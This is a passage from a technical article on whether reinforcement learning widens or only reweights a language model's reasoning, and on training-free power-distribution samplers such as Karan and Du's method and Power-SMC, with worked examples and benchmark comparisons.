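Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset in two ways, by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions and by DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On Minerva, DAPO had higher accuracy on a single attempt, 40.8% against 36.0%. With 256 attempts, coverage was 66.9% after supervised fine-tuning, 63.2% for the base model and 55.2% after DAPO. Supervised fine-tuning maintained or increased coverage on all six benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four, so the network was capable of wider coverage than DAPO produced. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions also had higher coverage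 than its base model at every number of attempts they measured. Supplied solutions can show a model responses that it would almost never sample itself.

### The case for expansion

Researchers were still actively debating in August 2026 whether reinforcement learning expands the base model's set of strategies or reweights the ones it already has, according to *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026). In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) claim that prolonged reinforcement learning can find strategies that the base model cannot reach even with extensive sampling. They start from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and train it using GRPO with a KL penalty, measures to maintain exploration and periodic resets of the reference policy.

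*Scaling Up RL* (2025), which also studies prolonged training, gives practical reasons for such resets. During one long run, the model suddenly got worse at programming problems, and in other cases progress stalled as the KL divergence jumped. The remedy was to reset the reference policy and the optimizer's running record of past gradients.

Wu and colleagues' measurements support the claim for some tasks. The first ProRL model kept its lead over the base model on three reasoning puzzles, including one version of graph colouring, up to the largest number of samples they tried. The second version gained 48 questions, 39 of them outside mathematics. On a different graph-colouring task, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but the base model also solved every question within 2,048 attempts.

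On other tasks, the long training reduced coverage. In a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL solved 28% of questions with one attempt each, while the base model solved 4%. With 1,024 attempts, ProRL solved 30% and the base model solved 40%. Four of ProRL's eight authors also wrote *The Invisible Leash*, so these mixed results come partly from people who worked on ProRL.

A lead that lasts through 16,384 samples is compatible with exact reweighting, because resets can make very rare responses enormously more likely if each round comes near its optimum. A stronger test would use the limit on how much a single tilt can multiply a response's probability, which is 22,026 at β = 0.1 with a 0/1 reward. If one round of training with that penalty made a response a million times as likely, the tilt could not account for the increase.

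Such increases are possible in principle when a model learns to combine familiar steps. Suppose a solution needs ten independent choices, and the base model makes each one correctly 10% of the time. The whole solution has probability one in ten billion. If training on easier problems raises the accuracy of each choice to 90%, the probability of the whole solution rises to about 35%. A test with a few thousand samples would almost certainly miss this solution in the base model, even though each step was already common.

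### What pass@k can and cannot show

With many samples, a model has many chances to reach a correct answer by bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a uniform random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. With 1,024 guesses, the chance of at least one correct answer is 64%, and with 8,192 it is over 99.9%. Models don't guess uniformly, but even a rare shortcut can count as a success at these sample sizes.

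In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which requires both the reasoning and final answer to be correct. They argue that reinforcement learning does promote correct reasoning, and that their measure resolves the conflict with earlier results.

Suppose that in the toy prompt, response A reaches the right answer by sound reasoning and response B by unsound reasoning. The exact tilt would keep A at 93.75% of the accepted responses, because the verifier gives both the same reward. The drift would increase A's share, since A was already more common. A network might also shift toward sound reasoning because such reasoning works on more training prompts. An increase in the share of accepted responses with sound reasoning would therefore be evidence against the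 exact tilt, but a higher CoT-Pass@K alone would not, because the exact tilt also makes A more likely.

Lucky guesses don't explain all the crossings. The curves also crossed in programming, where a solution must pass unit tests, and in Lean. For each model, Yue and colleagues took the hardest GSM8K problems it solved, those with accuracy below 5%, and read every response with a correct answer. The base model had sound reasoning for 24 of 25 problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had sound reasoning for 5 of 6 problems, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the trained model for 4 of 6.

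Even careful readers can miss errors in a model's reasoning. Yue and colleagues print two responses from the base model as examples of correct reasoning on hard AIME problems. One of them adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the response still reaches the right answer, 73.

Whether a problem counts as reachable also depends on the number of samples, k. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 12% chance of solving it at least once in 128 samples and a 64% chance in 1,024. The same model can therefore appear to lack an ability in one study and have it in another. Comparing models at only one k also misses improvements on problems that both models almost always or almost never solve within k samples. At k = 256, for example, raising the success rate per sample from 5% to 99% barely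 changes the chance of solving the problem at least once.

Some of the reported differences also amount to only a few benchmark problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026) claims decisive evidence that reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can do. For Qwen3-14B, pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633 on 30 problems, a difference of one problem. Wu and colleagues report a ten-point gap between ProRL and its base model on AIME 2024 at 8,192 samples, a difference of three problems.

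Benchmark contamination, in which test problems appear in a model's training data, can also distort the comparison. The AIME 2024 problems were public before Qwen2.5 was released in September 2024. A base model trained on a solution may reproduce it in one of a thousand samples, which makes its coverage look wider and leaves fewer problems for reinforcement learning to add. The trained model starts with the same memorised solutions, so contamination alone doesn't explain why it fails on a problem the base model can solve, but training might make it less likely to produce a memorised answer.

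The largest models in these comparisons have 32 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues found that the 14-billion-parameter models lost far fewer questions than the 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL models. The models also differ in their starting points and training recipes, so this doesn't establish that size reduces the losses.

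## What is the power distribution, and how can one sample from it without training?

The trained models in these comparisons mostly became better at giving responses that their base models could already give. If this is most of what reinforcement learning does, a developer might get a similar effect by skipping the training and using a fixed rule to make likely responses more likely. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, propose raising the probability of every whole response to a power α above 1 and renormalising:

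π_α(y|x) = π_base(y|x)^α / Σ_y′ π_base(y′|x)^α

The power distribution raises the base model's probability of each response to the power α and renormalizes. At α = 1 it is the base model, and as α grows it concentrates on the most likely response. A response that is twice as likely as another under the base model becomes 16 times as likely at α = 4, the value Karan and Du found best for reasoning tasks. This reweighting needs no training data or verifier.

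### A tilt towards likelihood

The power distribution is a tilted policy with an unusual reward. Suppose the reward is the base model's own log-probability of the response, called the self-reward, and the base model is also the reference policy. The weight exp(r/β) is then π_base(y|x)^(1/β), and multiplying it by the reference probability gives

π_base(y|x) × π_base(y|x)^(1/β) = π_base(y|x)^(1 + 1/β)

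The optimum is therefore the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β, as Tomihari and Sato (2026) show in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*. An exponent of 2 corresponds to β = 1, and an exponent of 4 to β = 1/3. The partition function is always finite, because probabilities raised to a power above 1 add up to at most 1.

With the self-reward, dividing the objective by 1 + β simplifies it to the average log-probability of the policy's responses under the base model, plus 1/α times the policy's entropy. At α = 4, one more nat of entropy raises this sum as much as a quarter of a nat of average log-probability. The power distribution maximizes the sum, so it is the best compromise between likely and varied responses for a given α.

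Correctness is not part of this compromise. The table compares two tilts of the toy prompt at β = 1/3, one using the verifier's reward and the other using the self-reward.

| Response | Base model | Tilted by correctness | Power distribution, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.300 | 0.848 | 0.113 |
| B (correct) | 0.020 | 0.057 | 0.000002 |
| C (wrong) | 0.500 | 0.070 | 0.872 |
| D (wrong) | 0.180 | 0.025 | 0.015 |
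| Accuracy | 32% | 90% | 11% |

The most likely response is wrong, so the power distribution lowers accuracy. If the verifier had accepted C and rejected A, the last column would contain the same four probabilities, but accuracy would be 87%. Whether a higher exponent helps depends on how often the base model's likely responses are correct.

The power distribution also lacks two guarantees of the correctness tilt. The correctness tilt keeps A 15 times as likely as B, whereas the power distribution at α = 4 makes A 15⁴, or about 50,000, times as likely. The power distribution can also lower pass@k, and on this prompt it lowers pass@16 from 99.8% to 85%. Response E still has probability zero.

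The self-reward in this result comes from a fixed base model. If a developer instead trained to the optimum each round and used the new model as both the reference policy and the source of the next self-reward, the exponents would multiply, so five rounds at α = 2 would give an exponent of 32. If the developer reset only the reference policy and kept the original self-reward, five rounds would give an exponent of 6.

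### Why low temperature is not enough

Sampling from the power distribution resembles, but differs from, the low-temperature sampling that most sampling programs already offer. Low-temperature sampling raises each next-token distribution to the power α and renormalises it before drawing the token. The temperature is 1/α, so an exponent of 4 means a temperature of 0.25. The power distribution instead raises the probability of each whole response to the power α and renormalises once, over all responses.

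Suppose a model can write only three two-token strings: `ab` with probability 0.44, `ba` with 0.28 and `bb` with 0.28. Its first token is `a` with probability 0.44 and `b` with 0.56. At α = 2, the two methods weight the first token as follows.

| First token | Power distribution | Low temperature |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.44² = 0.194 | 0.44² = 0.194 |
| b | 0.28² + 0.28² = 0.157 | (0.28 + 0.28)² = 0.314 |
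| Probability of starting with a | 0.55 | 0.38 |

To weight each token, the power distribution raises the probability of every string that begins with it to the power α, then adds the results. Low-temperature sampling adds the probabilities first and then raises the sum to the power α. Karan and Du use this difference to prove that the two methods are not equivalent. In the example, low-temperature sampling makes the most likely string, ab, less likely than under the base model. In the limit of large α, low-temperature sampling always starts with b, while the power distribution always produces ab.

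Tomihari and Sato give the exact size of the gap. For two possible next tokens a and b,

(odds of a over b under the power distribution) / (odds of a over b at low temperature) = exp[(α − 1)(H_α(b) − H_α(a))]

Here H_α(a) is the Rényi entropy of the continuations after a, defined as log(Σ q^α)/(1 − α), where the sum is over the probabilities q of those continuations. It measures how widely probability is spread over them, and is zero if only one is possible and log n if n are equally likely. In the example, a has one continuation and b has two equally likely ones. The ratio is therefore exp(log 2) = 2, which raises the odds of a from 0.62 to 1.23.

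Compared with low-temperature sampling, the power distribution gives a token more weight if the rest of the response is predictable after it. At α = 4, having ten equally likely continuations instead of one divides a token's relative weight by 1,000. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a later paper also called *Reasoning with Sampling*, use this to prove that the two distributions can be almost disjoint, even on two-token strings. For example, *a* might start 25% of strings and have one continuation, while *b* starts the other 75% and has 100 equally likely ones. At α = 4, *a* then comes first in 1.2% of low-temperature samples and 99.99% of samples from the power distribution.

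Predictable continuations can be a sign of good reasoning. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that must answer 2 + 2. The model plans first 40% of the time and is then right in 95% of cases; otherwise it guesses and is right in 55%. With low-temperature sampling at α = 4, it plans only 16.5% of the time, because guessing is the more likely first step. Under the power distribution with the same α, it plans 55% of the time, because "plan, then answer 4" is the most likely complete response. Accuracy is 71% for the base model, 74% at low temperature and 86% under the power distribution.

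The example depends on there being only one way to write the plan, because the exponent applies to strings and so treats two wordings of the same argument as separate responses. If the correct plan had two equally likely wordings, each would have probability 0.19 instead of 0.38. The power distribution would then plan only 13% of the time, less often than low-temperature sampling does, and its accuracy would fall to 73%.

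### Revising one response at a time

Sampling exactly from the power distribution would require a sum over all possible responses, which has far too many terms to compute. But one pass of the model over a finished response gives its probability, and raising that to the power α gives its unnormalised probability under the power distribution. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method from statistical physics, needs only these unnormalised values.

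The algorithm holds one response y and repeatedly proposes a replacement y′. It accepts the replacement with probability

min{1, [π_base(y′)^α × q(y|y′)] / [π_base(y)^α × q(y′|y)]}

where q(y′|y) is the probability of proposing y′ from y. If it rejects the proposal, it keeps y. The normalising sum would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The two q terms correct for proposals that go more easily in one direction than in the other.

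This rule leaves the power distribution unchanged because, if many copies of the program held responses in the proportions given by that distribution, as many copies would move from y to y′ as from y′ to y. Copies that start in other proportions approach these as they take more steps, provided the proposals can eventually reach every response and do not cycle.

Karan and Du's version builds a response in blocks of 192 tokens:

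1. Extend the current text by one block, using the base model at temperature 1/α.
2. Pick a position anywhere in the text so far, with equal probability.
3. Keep everything before that position and regenerate the rest, again at temperature 1/α.
4. Compute the acceptance probability and either accept the new text or keep the old one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times, then return to step 1 until the response ends.

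In the two-token example with α = 2, low-temperature sampling proposes ab 38% of the time and each of the other strings 31% of the time. The algorithm always accepts a move from ba to ab. For a move from ab to ba, the ratio of the strings' probabilities under the power distribution is (0.28/0.44)² = 0.405, and the proposal correction is 0.382/0.309 = 1.235. Their product is 0.5, so the algorithm accepts half of these moves. If it starts from a low-temperature sample and cuts at either token with equal probability, the probability that the current string is ab rises from 0.38 to 0.44 after one revision step and to 0.55 after ten.

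Because the proposals come from low-temperature sampling, the acceptance test reduces to comparing the model's confidence while writing the new text and the old. Confidence at each regenerated token is measured by the sum of the α-th powers of all the next-token probabilities, which is close to 1 when the model is nearly certain and small when it is not. The acceptance probability is the product of these sums along the new text divided by the product along the old text, capped at 1, so the program is more likely to keep a revision if the model was more certain while writing it.

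### Why blocks help, and where the sampler gets stuck

Blocks give the program a series of easier targets, each of which is the power distribution over texts of the current length. The previous stage supplies a reasonable start for each one. Without blocks, the program would have to start from a complete response that might be very unlikely under the power distribution, and improve it by regenerating long stretches of text. The number of steps this takes can grow exponentially with length.

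These intermediate targets are flawed. The probability of a partial text already sums over everything that could follow it, so raising it to a power leads to the same error as low-temperature sampling. With blocks of one token in the two-token example, the first stage's target starts with *a* only 38% of the time. The second stage has to correct this by changing the first token, which Karan and Du's sampler allows because step 2 can cut anywhere in the text, including in earlier blocks.

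The program rarely cuts near the beginning of a long text, however. A response of 960 tokens takes five blocks and 50 revision steps, and the chance that at least one of these steps cuts at the first token is about 11%. Zhou and colleagues describe a proof whose early steps determine which of two strategies it uses. Later cuts mostly rewrite details within that strategy, so the program seldom tries the other one. The chain then mixes slowly, meaning that it takes many steps to approach its target.

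Zhou and colleagues keep the algorithm and change only how it chooses where to cut the sequence. They favour positions where the entropy of the next-token distribution has just jumped, because they expect a jump to mark a real choice. The acceptance formula includes a factor for the new cutting probabilities, so the target distribution stays the same. The base model's forward passes already provide the entropies, so the change adds almost no computation.

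They tested the idea by regenerating solutions to mathematics problems from different positions, with sixteen continuations from each. The number of distinct final answers was 63% of the number of continuations at positions with a large entropy jump and 47% at positions with little or no jump. This difference is moderate, so entropy jumps are only a rough guide to decisions.

They also prove that, in a simplified model, their method needs a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of decisions in a response. Uniform cuts need at least on the order of T/b steps, where T is the response length and b is the position of the first decision. For a 1,000-token response with five decisions, the first at token 10, the number of decisions is 5 and T/b is 100. The proof assumes that all complete paths are about equally likely and that entropy jumps occur only at decisions. Real text satisfies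 these assumptions only loosely.

### What the revisions cost

When the text is k blocks long, a cut at a random position regenerates about half of it, or kB/2 tokens, where B is the block size. With N revisions per stage, the total for a response of T tokens is

N × (B/2) × (1 + 2 + … + T/B) ≈ N T²/(4B)

Ordinary sampling generates T tokens, so the overhead is a factor of about NT/(4B). Karan and Du use N = 10 and B = 192, and their average response length on the MATH500 benchmark is T = 679. This gives about 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

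The true figure is somewhat higher because the approximation leaves out the tokens that extend the text and rounds down the sum over blocks. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, include both and get 1 + N(T/B + 1)/4, which is 12.3 for the same numbers. Variation in response length raises the overhead further, because the number of tokens generated grows with the square of the length. If half the responses had 358 tokens and half had 1,000, the average would still be 679, but the approximate formula would give an overhead of 10.8 instead of 8.84.

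Larger blocks reduce computation but make each stage a bigger jump, which needs more revisions. Karan and Du compare their overhead to one epoch of GRPO training with eight responses per prompt on a dataset of the same size. The comparison is fair for a single evaluation, but a developer trains a model once, whereas the revisions must be run every time someone asks a question.

The revisions also have to run one after another, because each starts from the result of the last. Azizi and colleagues found that Karan and Du's method took 10 to 43 times as long as ordinary sampling across four models and four benchmarks. Even if every cut fell within the latest block, ten revisions per block would generate about six times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

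### Looking ahead with rollouts

Ji and colleagues avoid revisions by trying to choose each token correctly the first time. They prove that the power distribution's next-token probabilities are the low-temperature ones multiplied by a look-ahead factor and renormalised:

π_α(token | prefix) ∝ π_base(token | prefix)^α × ζ(token)

The factor ζ(token) is the sum of the α-th powers of the probabilities of all continuations after that token. It has the same role as V in the general tilted policy. In the two-token example at α = 2, ζ is 1 after a and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 after b. Multiplying the low-temperature weights 0.194 and 0.314 by these factors gives 0.194 and 0.157, the weights of the power distribution.

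A program can estimate ζ because it is also an average. If the base model samples continuations at its normal temperature, the average of their probabilities raised to the power α − 1 equals ζ. The basic method for choosing one token is:

1. Take the eight tokens that the base model considers most likely.
2. For each one, sample eight continuations from the base model, called rollouts.
3. Raise the probability of each rollout to the power α − 1 and average the results to estimate ζ.
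4. Multiply each token's low-temperature weight by its estimated ζ and renormalise over the eight tokens.
5. Correct the resulting probabilities for bias, draw a token and continue.

The correction is necessary because step 4 divides one noisy estimate by a sum of noisy estimates, which makes the ratio biased even though each estimate of ζ is right on average. Ji and colleagues use the jackknife, a standard technique that recomputes the probabilities with one rollout left out at a time. With M rollouts, the corrected value is M times the original estimate minus (M − 1) times the average of the leave-one-out estimates. This reduces the bias from order 1/M to 1/M².

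Doing this for every token with full-length rollouts would be very slow, so Ji and colleagues shorten the rollouts and work in blocks of 192 tokens. Both the short rollouts and the restriction to eight candidates add some error. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, their method took 0.22 minutes per problem, compared with 2.5 minutes for Karan and Du's. The smallest difference they report was 0.25 minutes for their method against 0.63 for Karan and Du's.

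The more serious difficulty, which also affects V, is that a small sample can miss a rare continuation that dominates the average. Suppose one continuation after a token has probability 0.1, and the other 90% is spread over continuations with a probability of one in a million each. At α = 4, ζ is about 0.0001, and nearly all of it comes from the single likely continuation. Eight rollouts miss that continuation 43% of the time, and the estimate is then about 10⁻¹⁸, an error the jackknife cannot correct.

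Ji and colleagues also prove that the estimate converges with high probability. They state the required number of rollouts in terms of accuracy and confidence alone, but the constant in their proof grows exponentially with response length. The guarantee therefore provides little support for using eight rollouts, and the evidence for that number comes from experiments.

### Many candidates at once

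Azizi and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo, which develops a group of candidate responses in parallel and periodically replaces the weak ones with copies of the strong ones. Their method, Power-SMC, works as follows with its standard settings:

1. Start 64 candidates with equal weights.
2. Extend each candidate by one token at temperature 1/α.
3. Multiply its weight by π_base(token | prefix)^α / q(token | prefix), where q is the low-temperature probability of the token it drew.
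4. Every 64 tokens, check whether a few candidates hold most of the weight. If so, draw a new group of 64 in proportion to the weights, copying some candidates and dropping others, and reset the weights to be equal.
5. When all the candidates have finished, pick one at random in proportion to its weight.

The check in step 4 uses the effective sample size. The weights are first scaled to add up to 1, and the effective sample size is 1 divided by the sum of their squares. It equals 64 if all 64 weights are equal and approaches 1 if one candidate has nearly all the weight. Four candidates with weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an effective sample size of 1.9. Power-SMC draws a new group when the effective sample size falls below 32.

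In the two-token example at α = 2, about 38% of the candidates start with a and 62% with b. The first token multiplies every candidate's weight by the same number, and the second multiplies it by 1 after a and 0.5 after b. The candidates starting with a therefore hold 0.38/(0.38 + 0.31) = 55% of the total weight, which matches the probability of starting with a under the power distribution.

At temperature 1/α, the multiplier equals the sum of the α-th powers of the next-token probabilities, so it does not depend on which token a candidate drew. The same sum is the measure of confidence that determines whether Karan and Du's sampler accepts a revision. Azizi and colleagues prove that sampling at this temperature is the only proposal using just the text so far that removes all the randomness due to the token drawn.

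Tomihari and Sato prove that the best proposal for the next token is the power distribution's own next-token probability, which requires knowing the continuations. This is compatible with the result of Azizi and colleagues because the two papers define the weights using different intermediate targets. Azizi and colleagues score a partial text by its own probability raised to α, while Tomihari and Sato score it by its true share of the power distribution, which includes the look-ahead factor. In the example, low temperature keeps the weights equal at the first token but not at the second. The ideal proposal would keep them equal throughout, but computing it requires solving the same problem the sampler is meant to solve.

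Candidates' weights can diverge quickly over a long response. A candidate's log-weight is −(α − 1) times the total Rényi entropy of the next-token distributions along its path. Suppose two candidates average 0.10 and 0.12 nats per token. At α = 4, the first has 47 times the weight of the second after 64 tokens, and about 10¹³ times after 500. If no candidates were replaced, the final choice would nearly always be the candidate with the most predictable path.

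Azizi and colleagues slow this down by raising α gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens. At each increase, they correct the weights based on the whole text so far, so the final target doesn't change. In one test, the effective sample size at the first check was 27.5 with the gradual increase and 14.5 without it.

Replacement also reduces diversity among the candidates. On average, only about 14 of the 64 survive each replacement, so after several rounds most of the group may share the same opening. Karan and Du's sampler can still go back and change an opening, but Power-SMC cannot recover one it has dropped. A promising solution that starts with an uncertain passage is especially at risk of being dropped. *Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling* (2026), which also applies sequential Monte Carlo to the power distribution, cites the loss of diversity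 in reasoning paths as motivation for its design.

Power-SMC generates 64 tokens for every token of the final response, far more than the roughly 12 that Karan and Du's method generates at typical lengths. It is still much faster, because a GPU can extend all 64 candidates in one pass. Azizi and colleagues measured running times 0.8 to 3.1 times those of ordinary sampling. Peak memory rose from 15.5 to 18.4 gigabytes for a seven-billion-parameter model. These measurements were made with one question at a time, which leaves much of the GPU idle. On a server whose GPUs are already filled with many users' requests, the 64-fold increase in tokens would probably matter more.

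A developer can also do the extra sampling computation in advance, but this requires training. Tomihari and Sato used Karan and Du's sampler to answer 500 training problems, then fine-tuned the base model on the answers without checking whether they were correct. This is supervised training on samples from a tilted policy, so it minimises the forward KL divergence from the power distribution. The fine-tuned model then generates each response in a single pass, with the usual amount of computation.

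## How close does power sampling come to the gains from reinforcement learning?

On MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, Karan and Du's power sampler raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8% without training, while reinforcement learning with GRPO raised it to 78.5%. Power sampling thus achieved 87% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Low-temperature sampling, which requires almost no extra computation, achieved 67%.

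### Karan and Du's comparison

Karan and Du tested three models with α = 4 and a limit of 3,072 tokens per answer. Their GRPO models had trained on the MATH training set, which comes from the same collection as MATH500. The other three benchmarks test skills outside that training:

- HumanEval has 164 Python programming tasks with unit tests.
- GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions.
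- AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 general requests. GPT-4-turbo judges each answer against one of its own, and the score is a win rate adjusted for length.

The table gives the results from their October 2025 preprint, in per cent.

| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B**, base | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 1.6 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 | 2.1 |
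| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 | 2.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 | 2.4 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B**, base | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 7.1 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.3 |
| Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.6 |
| GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.6 |
| **Phi-3.5-mini-instruct**, base | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 | 14.8 |
| Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 | 18.2 |
| Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 | 17.7 |
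| GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 | 16.7 |

For both Qwen models, power sampling finished three to four points behind GRPO on MATH500. Low temperature accounts for most of its gain, 19.4 of 25.2 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 13.0 of 20.8 for Qwen2.5-7B. Reweighting whole responses therefore accounts for the other six to eight points. Two revisions per block produced about half of the sampler's total improvement over no revisions, and accuracy levelled off at ten revisions.

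The results for Phi-3.5-mini are weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. GRPO barely changed the model's MATH500 score, even though the training used that kind of problem, and lowered its HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%. The largest advantage Karan and Du report for power sampling, 59.8 points on HumanEval, is over this weakened model, which low-temperature sampling alone beat by 45 points.

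The HumanEval results for the Qwen models are more informative, but with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, power sampling leads GRPO by six of 164 tasks. GRPO leads on GPQA by two of 198 questions with the same model. Since GRPO training used only mathematics, the HumanEval comparison tests how well that training transfers to programming. It doesn't show how power sampling would compare with reinforcement learning that trained on programming tasks.

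Karan presented the work at ICLR 2026. In the slides, Karan claims that power sampling "nearly matches, if not outperforms, GRPO" across domains and base models, but also notes that how far sharpening explains reinforcement learning can depend on the setting.

### Likelihood and diversity

If GRPO mainly sharpens the base model, its answers should have high probability under the base model. Karan and Du checked this by plotting the average log-probability per token of MATH500 answers under Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Power sampling moved the answers towards higher likelihoods but left a noticeable spread. GRPO's answers clustered tightly at the highest likelihoods.

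The histogram is consistent with the sharpening account but doesn't establish it. Correct answers tend to be more likely under this base model, so rewarding only correctness would also move answers towards higher likelihoods. Comparing only the correct answers from each method would better separate the two explanations.

Power sampling also did better than GRPO when each method had several attempts. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, power sampling had a higher pass@k than GRPO at every k above 1, and its curve met the base model's near k = 16. Azizi and colleagues found that pass@16 reached about 98% with both their sampler and Karan and Du's, while GRPO levelled off near 90%. Ji and colleagues drew eight answers to each of 100 problems and found that the answers repeated at a rate of 58% with low-temperature sampling, 63% with their sampler and 83% with GRPO.

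These curves show that power sampling avoids GRPO's loss of variety, but they count only final answers and leave out the computation used to produce them. Sixteen answers from Karan and Du's sampler take about as many tokens as 140 ordinary samples, and sixteen from Power-SMC, the sampler of Azizi and colleagues, involve 1,024 candidates. The curves therefore don't show that power sampling needs the least computation to find at least one correct answer.

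### The faster samplers

Ji and colleagues replaced revisions with short rollouts, and Azizi and colleagues replaced them with many parallel candidates. Both methods were much faster than Karan and Du's and slightly more accurate. The table compares them with GRPO and majority voting on MATH500. In majority voting, the model answers 16 times and the most common final answer is chosen.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
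|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 49.8 | 49.6 | 36.2 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 69.0 | 36.6 |
| Karan and Du | 70.6 | 74.8 | 42.4 |
| Ji and colleagues | 70.8 | 75.8 | 46.4 |
| Azizi and colleagues | 71.5 | 76.1 | – |
| Majority vote | 67.0 | 78.9 | 46.2 |
| GRPO | 74.0 | 78.5 | 49.2 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, Power-SMC took 1.6 times as long as ordinary sampling, while Karan and Du's method took 28 times as long. Raising α gradually and replacing weak candidates both improved Power-SMC's accuracy. In ablation runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy was 76.2% with both, 74.0% when α started at 4, and 72.6% when the program never replaced weak candidates.

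The papers are not fully independent replications. For both Qwen models, their MATH500 scores for the base model, low-temperature sampling and Karan and Du's sampler are identical to those in the original paper, which suggests that the papers reused its results.

Like power sampling, majority voting needs no reward or training. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it beat all three samplers and slightly exceeded GRPO. It was weaker with Qwen2.5-7B, and it needs final answers that a program can compare. For short numerical answers, though, a developer who can generate 16 samples should try voting before building a power sampler.

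The results for DeepSeek-Math-7B differ from those for the Qwen models. On MATH500, low temperature achieved almost none of GRPO's gain, Karan and Du's sampler achieved about half, and the rollout method achieved 78% of it. GRPO also led on HumanEval, with 52.4% against 48.7% for the rollout method, even though Ji and colleagues describe GRPO's training as mathematical, so the advantage of power sampling on code doesn't extend to every model.

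Power sampling's largest reported lead over GRPO on code with a Qwen model is also doubtful. Azizi and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B scores 78.1% on HumanEval with Power-SMC and 56.1% after GRPO. Their GRPO figure is the same as Karan and Du's, but they report 64.0% for the model before GRPO, where Karan and Du reported 32.9%. GRPO therefore lowers the score by eight points in the first paper's figures and raises it by 23 in the second's. The 22-point lead probably compares scores from two test procedures, and testing the GRPO model under the newer one would settle the matter.

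### Do the samplers reach the power distribution?

These gains may not come from the power distribution itself. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue that with practical amounts of computation, all three samplers mostly search for likely responses instead of drawing from their stated target.

Their evidence is most direct for Power-SMC. With 64 candidates and α = 4, the effective sample size fell to about 8 within 64 tokens of each replacement. By the end of one run, the candidates had only six distinct openings among them. On one MATH500 problem, the final candidates had nearly the same narrow range of likelihoods at α = 1.5, 2 and 4, whereas samples from the true power distributions should become more likely as α rises.

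A collapsed group matters less if the user needs only one answer. Separate runs can still give different answers, and Azizi and colleagues measured pass@k with separate runs. Talwar and colleagues took all their attempts from a single run because separate runs would have taken too much compute. Their low pass@k for Power-SMC therefore doesn't contradict the earlier result.

Talwar and colleagues ran Karan and Du's sampler in chains of 400 revisions. As α rose, the chains increasingly stayed in one place, and the sampler accepted almost no revisions except those that raised the likelihood. They attribute this to the likelihood ratio overwhelming the correction for how each revision was proposed.

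That explanation doesn't fit Karan and Du's temperature, at which acceptance depends only on the model's confidence along the two texts. Differences in confidence can also make the sampler almost greedy. Suppose a revision regenerates 340 tokens and the model's average Rényi entropy per token is 0.02 nats higher along the new text. At α = 4, the sampler would accept the revision about once in 700 million attempts. The chain would still get stuck, but because it favours predictable text, which is not quite the same as likely text.

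The case against the rollout method is mainly theoretical. Talwar and colleagues point out that the likelihoods of long rollouts can differ by hundreds of nats, so the most likely rollout determines nearly the whole average. The program then picks the block with that rollout, almost regardless of α. But the settings do affect accuracy, even if the estimates are poor. Ji and colleagues got their best results with α at 4 or 5 and worse ones at 8, and removing their bias correction lowered accuracy by 4.3% on average.

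### A simpler search

Talwar and colleagues then tested whether a plain search for likely text could do as well. Best-of-N sampling draws N complete responses and keeps the one with the highest score, which here is either the total log-probability under the base model or the average per token. Their variant with resampling extends 16 candidates at low temperature. After every 64 tokens, it keeps the four most likely and copies them to bring the group back to 16. Unlike Power-SMC, it neither replaces candidates at random nor uses weights to correct towards a target distribution.

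The table gives their accuracy on MATH500, followed by GPQA.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 / 28.6 | 73.1 / 35.9 | 38.9 / 29.1 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 / 31.4 | 75.4 / 35.1 | 41.7 / 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 / 31.9 | 76.9 / 35.8 | 46.6 / 28.0 |
| Best-of-N, average | 67.2 / 32.2 | 77.0 / 36.5 | 43.8 / 28.7 |
| Best-of-N, total | 62.6 / 32.2 | 75.9 / 36.5 | 43.8 / 28.6 |
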